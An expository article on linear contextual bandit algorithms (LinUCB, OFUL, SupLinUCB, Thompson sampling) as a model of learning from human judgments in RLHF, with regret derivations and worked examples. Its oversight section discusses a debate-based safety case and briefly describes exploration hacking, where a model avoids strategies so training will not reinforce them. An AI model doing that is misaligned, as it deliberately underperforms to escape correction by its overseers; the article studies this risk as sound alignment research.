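# Linear contextual bandits over learned embeddings as a model of language-model reward

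## Prompts, outputs, regret and the linear reward assumption

A linear contextual bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error. A learner faces a sequence of situations, takes one action in each, and receives a noisy reward for that action alone. The expected reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the situation and the action, with weights unknown to the learner. In a recommender system, a classic use of the model, the situation is a visitor to a website and the action is the article the site displays. Theorists also apply the model to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the practice of training a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. In that case, the situation is a prompt, the action is the text the language model returns, and the features come from inside a neural network.

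The linear bandit model is appealing because its guarantees depend on the number of features instead of the number of texts, and a language model can return far more texts than anyone could judge.

### Rounds, judgments and regret

In round t, the language model receives a prompt xₜ, called the context in bandit theory. It gives an output yₜ, called the action, and a judge scores it. The expected score of output y for prompt x is r(x, y). The actual score in round t is r(xₜ, yₜ) plus random noise, since two people, or one person on two days, may score the same text differently. The judge doesn't score the other outputs the model could have given. This restriction is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a player sees the payout only of the machine just played. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, the correct label for a photograph determines the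 error of every label a classifier could have chosen.

Regret measures what learning costs under this restriction. It is the total expected reward lost, over T rounds, against the best available output in each round:

R(T) = Σₜ [ maxᵧ r(xₜ, y) − r(xₜ, yₜ) ], with t running from 1 to T.

Average regret is R(T)/T. If regret grows as 10√T, the total rises from 100 after 100 rounds to 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, while the average falls from 1 to 0.1. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T, so its average stays constant.

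Regret counts every poor output the learner produces while learning, which suits a deployed system whose outputs people act on. It suits a laboratory less well if the laboratory trains a model before releasing it. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats RLHF as a contextual bandit and evaluates training by the expected shortfall of the finished policy (the rule that maps prompts to outputs). It uses regret for deployment, when the model answers users and gathers more feedback from them.

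If a learner treats every output as a separate action, it learns nothing about one output from a judgment of another, so it must try each at least once to be sure of finding the best. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces a language model uses to build text), a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens.

### The linear reward assumption

Some structure has to connect the outputs, so that a judgment of one is also evidence about others. An embedding supplies it: a vector φ(x, y) of d numbers that represents a prompt together with an output. Under the linear reward assumption, a single unknown vector θ satisfies

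r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y)

for every prompt and every output. Because the same θ serves all prompts, a judgment of an answer about cookery can sharpen the prediction for an answer about tax law, to the extent that their embeddings overlap. Theorists usually add that φ and θ have bounded length, which keeps the rewards bounded too.

A toy example shows how much the linear reward assumption helps. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), a study of bandit problems that involve text, includes a test environment whose reward is linear in three interpretable features of a description: its readability, its polarity (how positive the tone is) and its subjectivity (how much of it is opinion). Our example uses the same features and assumes that a judge's hidden weights on them are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3. The prompt asks why the sky is blue, and there are four answers to choose from.

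| Answer | Readability | Polarity | Subjectivity | Expected judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

Suppose the learner gives A, B and C in turn and the scores have no noise. Its regret against D over the three rounds is 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.26 = 0.67. The scores give it three equations in three unknowns, which have exactly one solution because none of the three feature vectors is a linear combination of the other two. The learner can therefore compute θ, predict 0.63 for D, and choose D next, although no judge has scored it. It could predict the score of any further answer the same way. With noisy scores, it would need more than three judgments, but there would still be only three unknowns, however many answers there were.

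The assumption requires only that reward be linear in φ. The map from text to φ can be arbitrarily complicated, and in a language model it is very complicated. Every reward function is linear in some embedding. If each output has its own coordinate, set to 1 for that output and 0 for the rest, then θ is the list of rewards. But that embedding has as many dimensions as there are outputs, so it doesn't simplify the problem. The assumption matters when d is far smaller than the number of outputs and the learner knows φ before the judgments arrive.

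Theorists did not pick linearity only for convenience. A reward model, the network that RLHF trains to predict human judgments, normally ends in a linear function. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, the most common implementation appends a small linear head to a language model: the network processes the prompt and the output, and the head turns the hidden state at the last token into one score by a weighted sum. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural propriety, has this design. Its score is a weight vector times the last hidden state, plus a constant, on top of Qwen3 networks of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. (The constant changes nothing, since an extra coordinate of φ that always equals 1 absorbs it.)

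If φ is the hidden state and θ is the weights of the head, the reward model is a linear bandit's reward function. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) were early to treat it this way, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that φ is known and fixed, and note that it usually comes from removing the last layer of the pre-trained model. The assumption has since become routine. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) call it "widely used" in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adopts it with a known feature map. Cho and Sun (2026) give the fullest defence, in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*. They point out that practitioners often freeze a pre-trained network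 and train only a light head, which takes less compute and limits overfitting. For that design, a linear reward is a natural approximation that is tractable to analyse.

The defence of the linear reward assumption has two gaps. First, many reward models do not have a frozen embedding. *CRISP* trains the network and the head together, so the embedding φ changes with every batch of judgments. Zhu and colleagues concede in a footnote that the same can happen in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, but they hold φ fixed "for simplicity of theoretical analysis". Second, some reward models have no linear head. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, lists models that write critiques alongside those that output a number, as well as methods that train the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

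The other gap would remain even if every laboratory froze its networks. The linear reward assumption requires the judge's expected score to be linear in φ. A linear head makes only the model's score linear in φ, and no choice of architecture can ensure the same for the judge's, so whether the assumption holds is an empirical question.

### Why oversight research uses regret

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback to AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Some of this research relies on regret, based on an argument in Paul Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over long periods counts. Developers can then keep retraining the system on the decisions that come up. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while,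 but it adapts before the damage adds up.

Two quantities make this precise. The first, ρ, is the largest difference in expected utility that any single decision can make, on the supposition that the system behaves well ever after. The second, k, is the latency: developers can train on all data up to step t before the system has to act at step t + k. Christiano's goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve over T decisions. To get there he starts from a run in which every decision is the aligned model's and swaps in the actual decisions one at a time. Each swap costs the difference between two outputs at one step, and the costs sum to the total loss, so a long-run question about alignment becomes a sum of per-round losses of the kind that online learning theory bounds. (The yardstick is an aligned model of comparable ability, which may fall short of the best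 output in every round.)

If we ignore the hidden constant and set k = 100, the average loss per decision is at most 100ρ/√T. After 10,000 decisions this bound equals ρ, which is the most a decision can lose anyway, so the bound is uninformative. After 100 million decisions it is 0.01ρ.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply the bound to a more concrete plan. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, was written largely at the UK AI Security Institute and concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company. Two copies of the model debate each answer, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training continues during deployment. They write that the loss would be within O(ρk√T) if the training objective were perfect, and suggest O(ρk√T + ρε′T) for an imperfect one, where ε′ is the fraction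 of cases in which the trained system still errs. The second term grows in proportion to T. If ε′ is 0.01, it adds 0.01ρ for every decision, and in the example above it overtakes the first term after 100 million decisions.

Neither version has an explicit term for the number of possible outputs, but O(·) notation can hide one because that number does not depend on T. For K outputs with nothing in common, the best possible guarantee for any algorithm grows as √(KT), which is useless when K = 10⁴⁷⁰. Christiano also notes that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, has a proven √T bound only for convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. He expects something similar to hold in practice, relative to the best model that training can find, but says that the argument is heuristic.

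In an online exchange about his research agenda, a questioner pointed out to Christiano that a standard bandit bound seemed to require an exponential number of judgments. Christiano replied by distinguishing the size of the hypothesis class, which is the set of candidate models against which the learner competes, from the difficulty of exploration, which is roughly how many options a learner must try at random before it is sure of a useful signal. The two appear as separate factors in the regret bound for Exp4, a bandit algorithm that learns from a set of N candidate policies. Over T rounds with K possible outputs, its regret is of order √(TK log N). The hypothesis class enters only through its logarithm, so even 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates contribute a factor of about 2,300 under the root, while K enters there linearly.

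But K is only an upper bound on the difficulty of exploration, and Christiano expected the true difficulty often to be much lower. A learner that can imitate a demonstrated good answer does not have to find one by chance, and many reinforcement learning problems with huge domains turn out to be tractable. He granted that this difficulty is hard to formalize and proposed to check it by experiment. The linear reward assumption is one way to formalize it. If it holds, the learner only has to explore the d directions of the embedding, and algorithms such as LinUCB and OFUL achieve regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, independent of K.

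That would meet only part of what the safety case needs. Buhl and colleagues ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward, and they call the lack of one a major gap. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. A linear bandit algorithm uses an explicit rule to choose among the outputs it is given. If the language model proposes those outputs and leaves some out, a regret bound over the proposed outputs does not cover the missing ones.

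### Judged reward and correctness

Regret, as defined above, is calculated entirely from expected judgments, so a small regret shows only that the learner has found outputs the judge scores highly, not that the judge is right.

Suppose that answer D, the most readable of the four answers about the sky, claims that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. None of the three features measures whether an answer is true. If the judge spots the error and marks D down, the linear model is wrong about the judge, and the first score for D will contradict the learner's prediction of 0.63. If the judge misses the error, the linear model is exactly right about the judge, so the learner settles on D and regret stops growing, but every user gets a false answer and more judgments of the same kind would not reveal the error.

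Let c(x, y) be the score that a fully informed judge would give, and suppose the actual judge's expected score is always within b of it. In each round, the judge may overrate the chosen output by b and underrate the best one by b, so regret measured against c is at most R(T) + 2bT. On a scale from 0 to 1, a systematic error of 0.05 can therefore add an average of 0.1 to the regret per round, however long learning continues.

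Random errors do not appear in this bound, because r is already an average over them. Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction for debate. They expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out in training but worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by arguments that play on human biases. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that an OFUL-type method that treats imperfect feedback as if it came from an ideal judge can incur more regret than necessary, even with a single prompt and an exactly linear reward. For evidence on how far human judgments stray from the truth, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the right answer is known, though they add that the results may not carry over to questions where it is not.

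## How LinUCB, OFUL and related algorithms choose an output

Even if the linear reward assumption holds, the learner predicts the judge's scores from a few noisy judgments. Always giving the output with the highest predicted score can therefore miss a better one that looks mediocre only because no judge has scored anything like it. LinUCB and OFUL, the two best-known linear bandit algorithms, address this through optimism. They rate each output by the highest expected reward that is still plausible given the judgments so far, and they give the output with the highest rating.

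### One round, step by step

A round begins with a prompt and a set of candidate outputs, each with an embedding φ. (For a ready-made φ, Koehler (2026), in *Understanding LinUCB*, a university lecture, suggests a vector from Google's Gemini service.) The learner first estimates θ by ridge regression, which finds the vector that minimises

Σₛ (scoreₛ − θ·φₛ)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where s runs over the past rounds. The sum measures how badly θ fits the past scores. The last term penalises long vectors, with a strength λ > 0 that the learner fixes in advance. The solution needs only two running totals:

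V = λI + Σₛ φₛφₛᵀ, b = Σₛ scoreₛ φₛ, and then θ̂ = V⁻¹b.

Here I is the identity matrix and V is the design matrix. V is d × d and b has d entries, so the learner's memory does not grow with the number of judgments. The term λI makes V invertible from the first round, when the learner has fewer than d judgments. V records which outputs the judge has scored, but not the scores.

The estimate θ̂ will not equal θ exactly. The learner therefore keeps a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all vectors θ′ with

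(θ′ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ′ − θ̂) ≤ β².

If θ′ differs from θ̂ in a direction that many past outputs share, the left side is large, because θ′ would fit many past scores poorly. If θ′ differs only in a direction in which no past output has a component, the left side is just λ times the squared difference. The ellipsoid is therefore narrow in tested directions and long in untested ones.

The highest reward that any vector in the ellipsoid gives to an output is

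θ̂·φ + β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The first term is the prediction and the second is the exploration bonus. The square root is the width of the output, and β, the radius of the ellipsoid, is the bonus weight. The learner gives the output with the highest sum. After the judge scores it, the learner adds φφᵀ to V and the score times φ to b, and the next round begins.

The bonus is large in directions the learner has not tested and shrinks as it tests them. Suppose an output's embedding has length 1 and points along one coordinate axis, n past outputs had the same embedding, and the others had no component in that direction. The entry of V for that direction is λ + n, so the width is 1/√(λ + n). With λ = 1, the width is 1 before any tests, 0.5 after three and 0.1 after 99. For an output that mixes several such directions, the squared width is the sum of the squared widths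 for each direction, weighted by the square of the output's component in that direction. One large untested component therefore keeps the bonus large, even if the learner has tested the other directions many times.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) introduced LinUCB in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, where they also give the same formula a Bayesian interpretation. Koehler derives it in full. The initial belief about θ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance a in every coordinate, and the noise in the scores is Gaussian with variance σ². If λ = σ²/a, the belief about θ after the judgments is Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance σ²V⁻¹. The width times σ is then the standard deviation of the predicted reward. The bonus weight is σ times a constant that depends on how rarely the bound may fail, so noisier judges call for more exploration. Koehler uses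 the Gaussian assumptions only to motivate the formula, and the guarantees do not need them.

### An example with two features

Let d = 2 and λ = 1. The judge has given scores of 0.8 and 0.6 to two outputs, both with features (1, 0). Then V is diag(3, 1), b is (1.4, 0) and the estimate θ̂ is (0.467, 0). The average score was 0.7, but the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, as if the learner had seen a third such output with a score of 0. The learner now has to choose between two candidates.

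| Candidate | Features | Mean | Width | Sum, bonus weight 1 | Sum, bonus weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.467 | 0.577 | 1.044 | 0.755 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.280 | 0.872 | 1.152 | 0.716 |

With bonus weight 1, the algorithm picks B, although its predicted score is lower than A's. Most of B's width comes from the second feature, which no judged output has had. The most favourable vector in the ellipsoid for B is about (0.70, 0.92), which gives the second feature a high value that is still consistent with the scores so far. With weight 0.5, the algorithm picks A.

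If the algorithm picks B and the judge gives it 0.2, the estimate becomes (0.458, −0.036). B's mean falls to 0.245 and its width to 0.657, for a sum of 0.903. A's sum is 1.015, so after this one test of B, the algorithm chooses A next at weight 1.

The weight matters most when B is the better output. Let the true θ be (0.7, 0.8), so that A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 1.06, and let A score 0.7 every time. A learner with no bonus picks A forever. Judgments of A contain no information about the second feature, so the estimate for that feature stays at zero, B's prediction stays at 0.6 times A's, and the learner loses 0.36 in every round. With weight 0.5, the algorithm picks A seven more times and then tests B. With a constant weight of 0.3, it never tests B, because A's prediction approaches 0.7 while B's prediction plus bonus approaches only 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66. To be sure of finding the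 better output, the learner needs a rule for how large the weight must be.

### LinUCB and the Yahoo test

Li and colleagues developed LinUCB to choose news articles for Yahoo's front page, where a click counted as a score of 1 and no click as 0. In the simplest version, each article has its own weight vector, V and b, so a click on one article provides no information about another. The hybrid version adds weights that all articles share. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) later studied the version described above, which has a single shared weight vector. Only shared weights suit a language model, because it rarely gives the same output twice.

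The test used a log of clicks from a sample of Yahoo visitors who had been shown randomly chosen articles. Li and colleagues replayed this log and kept an event only if the algorithm under test chose the article that the visitor had seen. Because the logged articles were chosen uniformly at random, the kept events have the same distribution as events from a live run, but with K articles this keeps only about one event in K. The method does not work for free text, because the algorithm's output would almost never match the logged one.

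"A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation" tuned the bonus weight on one day's data, then ran each algorithm once on about 36 million events from a week in May 2009. The baseline, ε-greedy, usually shows the article with the highest overall click rate and occasionally shows a random one. Its click rate was 1.596 times that of random choice. LinUCB with separate weights for each article reached 1.795 times, which is 12.5% higher than ε-greedy.

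Most of that gain came from the features rather than the bonus. A version of ε-greedy with the same features and linear model, but no bonus, reached 1.769, a gain of 10.8%. These figures are for traffic on which every algorithm showed the article with the highest current estimate. The bonus made more difference on the traffic set aside for exploration, where LinUCB reached 1.647 and the feature-based ε-greedy reached 1.309. It also helped when data were scarce. With only 1% of the events to learn from, LinUCB with partly shared weights beat the baseline by 20.1%, while ε-greedy with the same features beat it by 8.8%. These models had at most 42 features per article, so the test is weak evidence about embeddings with thousands of coordinates.

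### A radius that survives dependent choices

Li and colleagues also gave a formula for the bonus weight, 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), where δ is the probability that the bound fails for a given output. For δ = 0.05, the weight is 2.36. They warned that this value might be too cautious in practice, so they tuned the weight instead. A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes the past scores are independent of one another given the features of the past outputs.

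In a bandit problem the data are not independent, because earlier scores influence which outputs the learner tests later. If a new kind of output gets an unluckily low first score, the learner is likely to drop it, so the estimate stays too low. If the first score is too high, the learner tries the output again, and later scores correct the error. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and a confidence bound for independent data does not account for this. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) write in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* that several authors mistakenly overlooked the dependence, and they list the LinUCB paper among the cases.

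Their own algorithm is OFUL, short for "optimism in the face of uncertainty linear bandit algorithm". They write its rule as a joint choice of an output and a vector in the ellipsoid that together give the highest reward. This is the same as adding the bonus to the prediction, so the advance lies in the radius:

βₜ = R √( 2 log( √(det Vₜ / det λI) / δ ) ) + √λ · S.

R limits the size of the noise and is roughly its standard deviation; R = 0.5 is enough for scores between 0 and 1. S is an upper limit on the length of θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, θ lies in the ellipsoid in every round. The determinant det Vₜ measures how much the learner has tested in all directions together, and each new output multiplies it by 1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ. The radius therefore grows fastest when the learner tests outputs with large widths.

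The two terms of the radius correspond to two sources of error in the estimate. If ηₛ is the noise in round s, then

θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹ Σₛ ηₛφₛ − λV⁻¹θ.

The last part arises because ridge regression shrinks the estimate towards zero. Its size, measured with V as in the definition of the ellipsoid, is at most √λ·S. The first part is accumulated noise, which the proof must bound without assuming independence. The proof assumes only that the noise in each round has mean zero, given all earlier rounds and the output the learner has just chosen, and that large noise is rare in the sense defined by R.

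Take R = 1 and any fixed vector u, and define

Mₜ(u) = exp( u·Σₛ ηₛφₛ − ½ Σₛ (u·φₛ)² ).

This quantity behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and never gets favourable odds. Whatever output the learner picks on the strength of past scores, the expected next value of Mₜ(u) is no higher than the present one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues then average Mₜ(u) over vectors u from a Gaussian distribution with covariance (λI)⁻¹, a technique called the method of mixtures. The average has a closed form:

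Mₜ = √(det λI / det Vₜ) · exp(Nₜ/2), where Nₜ = (Σₛ ηₛφₛ)ᵀ Vₜ⁻¹ (Σₛ ηₛφₛ).

The expected value of Mₜ is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Solving Mₜ ≤ 1/δ for √Nₜ gives the first term of the radius.

To extend the bound from a single round to all rounds at once, the argument has the gambler stop in the first round in which the bound fails. The gambler's expected fortune is still at most 1 then, so the probability that such a round ever comes is at most δ. The bound is called self-normalized because the matrix that scales the noise, Vₜ, comes from the same outputs as the noise sum. The argument also appears in a preprint by the same authors, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011).

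In the two-feature example, R = 0.5, S = 1 and δ = 0.05 give a radius of 2.33, and OFUL picks B, whose sum is 2.31 against 1.81 for A. After B scores 0.2, the radius is 2.38 and OFUL narrowly picks B again, by 1.81 to 1.79, whereas the algorithm with weight 1 went back to A. All four sums are above 1, the top of the scale. OFUL's guarantee requires extra exploration in the early rounds, even of an output that has just scored badly.

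Earlier valid radii lead to much higher regret. In an experiment with two features and 10,000 rounds, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared OFUL with ConfidenceBall, a 2008 algorithm with a wider ellipsoid, and they describe the improvement as an order of magnitude. They also tested a variant of OFUL that recomputes its optimistic vector only when det V has grown by a constant factor. It had similar regret with about 350 times less computation.

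The names have since become partly interchangeable. For example, *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) cites the OFUL paper as its source for LinUCB.

### SupLinUCB: splitting the data

Chu and colleagues solved the dependence problem differently, by changing the algorithm so that the old proof works. They adapted a construction that Peter Auer published in 2002 for a related algorithm. Their version, SupLinUCB, sorts past rounds into about ln T separate sets, one for each level of precision, so a run of 10,000 rounds has about nine sets. It computes each level's estimate and widths from that level's set alone.

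In each round the learner starts at level 1 with all K candidates. At level s, it takes one of three steps, where "width" now includes the bonus weight:

1. If every remaining candidate has a width of at most 1/√T, the learner gives the one with the highest optimistic sum and adds the round to no set.
2. If some width is larger than that but none exceeds 2⁻ˢ, the learner discards every candidate whose optimistic sum is more than 2¹⁻ˢ below the highest, and moves to level s + 1.
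3. Otherwise it gives a candidate whose width exceeds 2⁻ˢ and adds the round to the set for level s.

Whether a round enters the set for level s depends on scores at lower levels and on the widths at level s, which are computed from features alone. Because it never depends on the scores in the set itself, those scores are independent given the features, and a standard inequality for independent variables gives the confidence bound.

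The drawback of SupLinUCB is that each estimate ignores most of the data, and the learner records nothing from the rounds in which it is most certain. Chu and colleagues say that plain LinUCB is probably sufficient in practice and that they changed it to make the proof work. Their proof also needs the bound to hold for each of the K candidates separately, so the bonus weight, √(½ ln(2TK/δ)), depends on K. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 3.1 for 1,000 candidates and about 23 for the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens. OFUL's radius does not depend on K, because its ellipsoid covers θ itself and therefore gives bounds for every output at once. However, SupLinUCB's regret bound grows more slowly with d when K is moderate.

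### Linear Thompson sampling: a random draw

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores through random sampling instead of optimism. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Zhou, 2015) lists its linear version alongside LinUCB, and Agrawal and Goyal proved a regret bound for it in 2013. In each round, the learner draws a vector θ̃ from a Gaussian distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance v²V⁻¹, chooses the output with the highest θ̃·φ, and updates V and b as before. The scale v controls how much the learner explores, as the bonus weight does in LinUCB.

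The draws vary most in untested directions, so an output that points in such a direction ranks first in some rounds and low in others. In the two-feature example with v = 1, the learner picks B with probability about 41%. After the judge scores B at 0.2, that probability falls only to 38%, whereas LinUCB with weight 1 switches entirely from B to A. Once the learner has a draw, it only has to maximise a linear score, with no square-root term to add for each candidate. This matters when there are too many outputs to list.

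### Phased elimination and optimal design

LinUCB, OFUL and Thompson sampling decide what to test one round at a time. If the set of outputs stays the same, the learner can instead plan a whole batch of tests before it sees any of their scores. Statisticians call such a plan a design: a probability distribution ρ over outputs, where ρ(a) is the share of the tests that go to output a. Let φₐ be the embedding of output a and define

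G(ρ) = Σₐ ρ(a) φₐφₐᵀ, g(ρ) = maxₐ φₐᵀ G(ρ)⁻¹ φₐ.

Without the λI term, the design matrix after n tests in these proportions is nG(ρ). The largest squared width of any output is then g(ρ)/n, so an optimal design minimises g(ρ).

The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, from 1960, gives the size of that minimum. For a finite set of embeddings that span all d dimensions, these three statements about a design ρ* are equivalent:

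1. ρ* minimises g.
2. ρ* maximises log det G(ρ).
3. g(ρ*) = d.

In addition, some optimal design tests at most d(d + 1)/2 different outputs. For any design ρ, the average of φₐᵀG(ρ)⁻¹φₐ, weighted by ρ, is the trace of G(ρ)⁻¹G(ρ), which is d. The maximum g(ρ) cannot be below the average, so it is at least d. Some design always attains d, though this part of the theorem is harder to prove. With such a design, the worst squared width after n tests is d/n, regardless of the number of outputs in the set.

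In the earlier example, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8). A third output, C = (0.8, 0.4), lies halfway between them. The optimal design puts half the tests on A and half on B, the extremes of the set, and none on C. This makes g equal to 2, the value given by the theorem. After 100 tests, the squared width is 0.02 for A and B but 0.01 for C, so the learner predicts C more precisely than the outputs it has tested. Outputs in the middle of the set therefore need no tests of their own. If 90 of the 100 tests had gone to A and the rest to B, the squared width for B would be 0.1.

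Phased elimination builds a bandit algorithm on this idea. In the version that Lattimore and colleagues analyse, each phase has a budget of m tests. The learner first computes a near-optimal design ρ over the remaining outputs, with g at most 2d. It tests each output a about mρ(a) times and estimates θ by least squares from this phase's data alone. It then discards every output whose predicted reward is more than 2√((4d/m) log(1/α)) below the best prediction, where α is a small failure probability. It doubles m and starts the next phase. The learner fixes all the tests of a phase before the first score arrives, so the scores cannot influence which outputs it tests in that phase. This avoids the dependence that invalidated the early LinUCB analysis, and a standard bound is enough.

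A design with g ≤ 2d needs at most 4d log log d + 16 different outputs, which is 627 for d = 100, while the exact theorem allows up to 5,050. However, the elimination rule discards outputs slowly. With d = 100, 1,000 outputs, a million rounds, noise with R = 1 and the value of α that Lattimore and colleagues use in their proof, the rule cannot discard an output until the seventh phase, after about 80,000 judgments, even if the predicted gap is 1, the whole reward scale.

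Phased elimination also needs the same outputs to be available in every phase. Lattimore and colleagues note that such algorithms do not adapt easily to changing contexts, for which researchers usually use optimistic methods. A deployed language model constantly receives new prompts, so LinUCB and OFUL fit it better. A laboratory that picks its own prompts can compute one design over all its pairs of prompt and output, since the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem applies to any finite set of vectors. It can then send the judges only the selected pairs.

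## The regret bound and its size at language-model dimensions

The d√T bound on OFUL's regret has a short derivation that shows why d matters so much when an embedding has thousands of coordinates.

### From the exploration bonus to d√T

Suppose θ lies in the confidence ellipsoid in every round, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Let w be the width of the output the learner chooses, so that its rating is its predicted reward plus βw. This rating is at least the best output's rating, which is at least the best output's true expected reward. The chosen output's true expected reward is at least its predicted reward minus βw. The regret of the round is therefore at most 2βw, or twice the bonus. It can be large only if the width is large, and each time the learner chooses an output with a large width, the widths of similar outputs shrink.

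The elliptical potential lemma limits how often large widths can occur. Each new output multiplies det V by 1 + w², so after T rounds

log(det V / det λI) = Σₜ log(1 + wₜ²).

If embeddings have length at most 1 and λ is at least 1, no width exceeds 1, and for such widths w² ≤ 2 log(1 + w²). The sum of the squared widths is thus at most twice the left side. The left side has a limit too. The eigenvalues of V add up to at most λd + T, and their product, the determinant, is largest when they are all equal. This gives

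Σₜ wₜ² ≤ 2d log(1 + T/(λd)),

which is about 2d log T when T is much larger than d. With two features, λ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the squared widths add up to at most 34, an average of 0.0034 per round. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the idea back to work on least squares by Lai, Robbins and Wei around 1980.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the widths is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. Hence

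R(T) ≤ 2β √( 2dT log(1 + T/(λd)) ).

The radius β grows as √(d log T), so the expression is of order d√T log T. One factor of √d comes from the number of directions the learner has to test, and the other from the size of the ellipsoid.

### Lower bounds

No algorithm can remove the factor d in general. Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) proved in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback* that every algorithm has regret of order at least d√T on some linear problem.

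A standard construction shows why. Suppose there are 2ᵈ outputs, one for each way of setting every coordinate of φ to +1/√d or −1/√d, and every coordinate of θ is +ε or −ε. The best output matches all d signs of θ, and each wrong sign adds 2ε/√d to the regret for that round. Each sign changes the expected score by ε/√d in either direction, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so the learner cannot reliably infer a sign from T judgments if ε/√d is below about 1/√T. If ε/√d equals 1/√T, the learner gets a constant fraction of the d signs wrong round after round. Each wrong sign then adds 2/√T to the regret per round, so total regret over T rounds is of order d√T.

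The vector θ in this construction has length d/√T, so if its length can be at most 1, T must be at least d². With fewer judgments, the signs are even harder to detect, and the learner loses a constant share of the attainable reward in every round. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) proves a general version for outputs whose embeddings fill an ellipsoid. For a unit ball and noise with standard deviation σ, regret is at least of the order of the smaller of dσ√T + d‖θ‖ and ‖θ‖T. If σ and ‖θ‖ are both 1, the second is smaller until T is about d², so worst-case regret grows in proportion to T until then.

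Less noise would lower that threshold, but averaging several judges does not reduce the total number of judgments needed. With ten judges per output, σ² and the number of rounds needed both fall to a tenth, but each round requires ten judgments.

When the learner chooses among only K outputs per round, a smaller rate is possible. Chu and colleagues prove that SupLinUCB's regret is of order √(dT ln³(KT ln T/δ)), and that no algorithm can achieve regret below order √(dT). For K up to 2^(d/2), *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) proves a lower bound of order √(dT log T log K) and gives a variant of SupLinUCB that matches it up to iterated logarithms. This is consistent with the d√T lower bound, whose construction needs 2ᵈ outputs, because when K = 2ᵈ, log K is about 0.69d and √(dT log K) is of order d√T.

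### How many judgments the bounds require

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds cannot exceed T, so a bound is informative only if it is below T. If we ignore constants and logarithms in T, the bound is d√T, which is below T once T exceeds d².

The last hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has dimension d = 4,096. The threshold is then 4,096², or about 16.8 million judgments. At one minute per judgment, that is 280,000 hours of work, or 140 person-years. With that many judgments, the bound only stops being trivial, and lowering the bound on average regret to 0.1 takes 100 times as many.

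Constants and logarithms make the threshold much higher. The full bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, for embeddings of length at most 1, is

R(T) ≤ 4 √( dT log(λ + T/d) ) · ( √λ·S + R √( 2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + T/(λd)) ) ).

The bound applies to rewards between −1 and 1, so regret is trivially at most 2T. The last column of the table shows where the bound falls below 2T when λ, S and R are all 1 and δ is 0.01.

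| Coordinates d | d² | Judgments needed, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65,536 | 39 million |
| 512 | 262,144 | 175 million |
| 768 | 589,824 | 420 million |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 15.5 billion |

Part of the difference arises because the published formula has a constant of 4 where the derivation above gives 2√2. Using 2√2 reduces the figure for d = 4,096 to about 7 billion.

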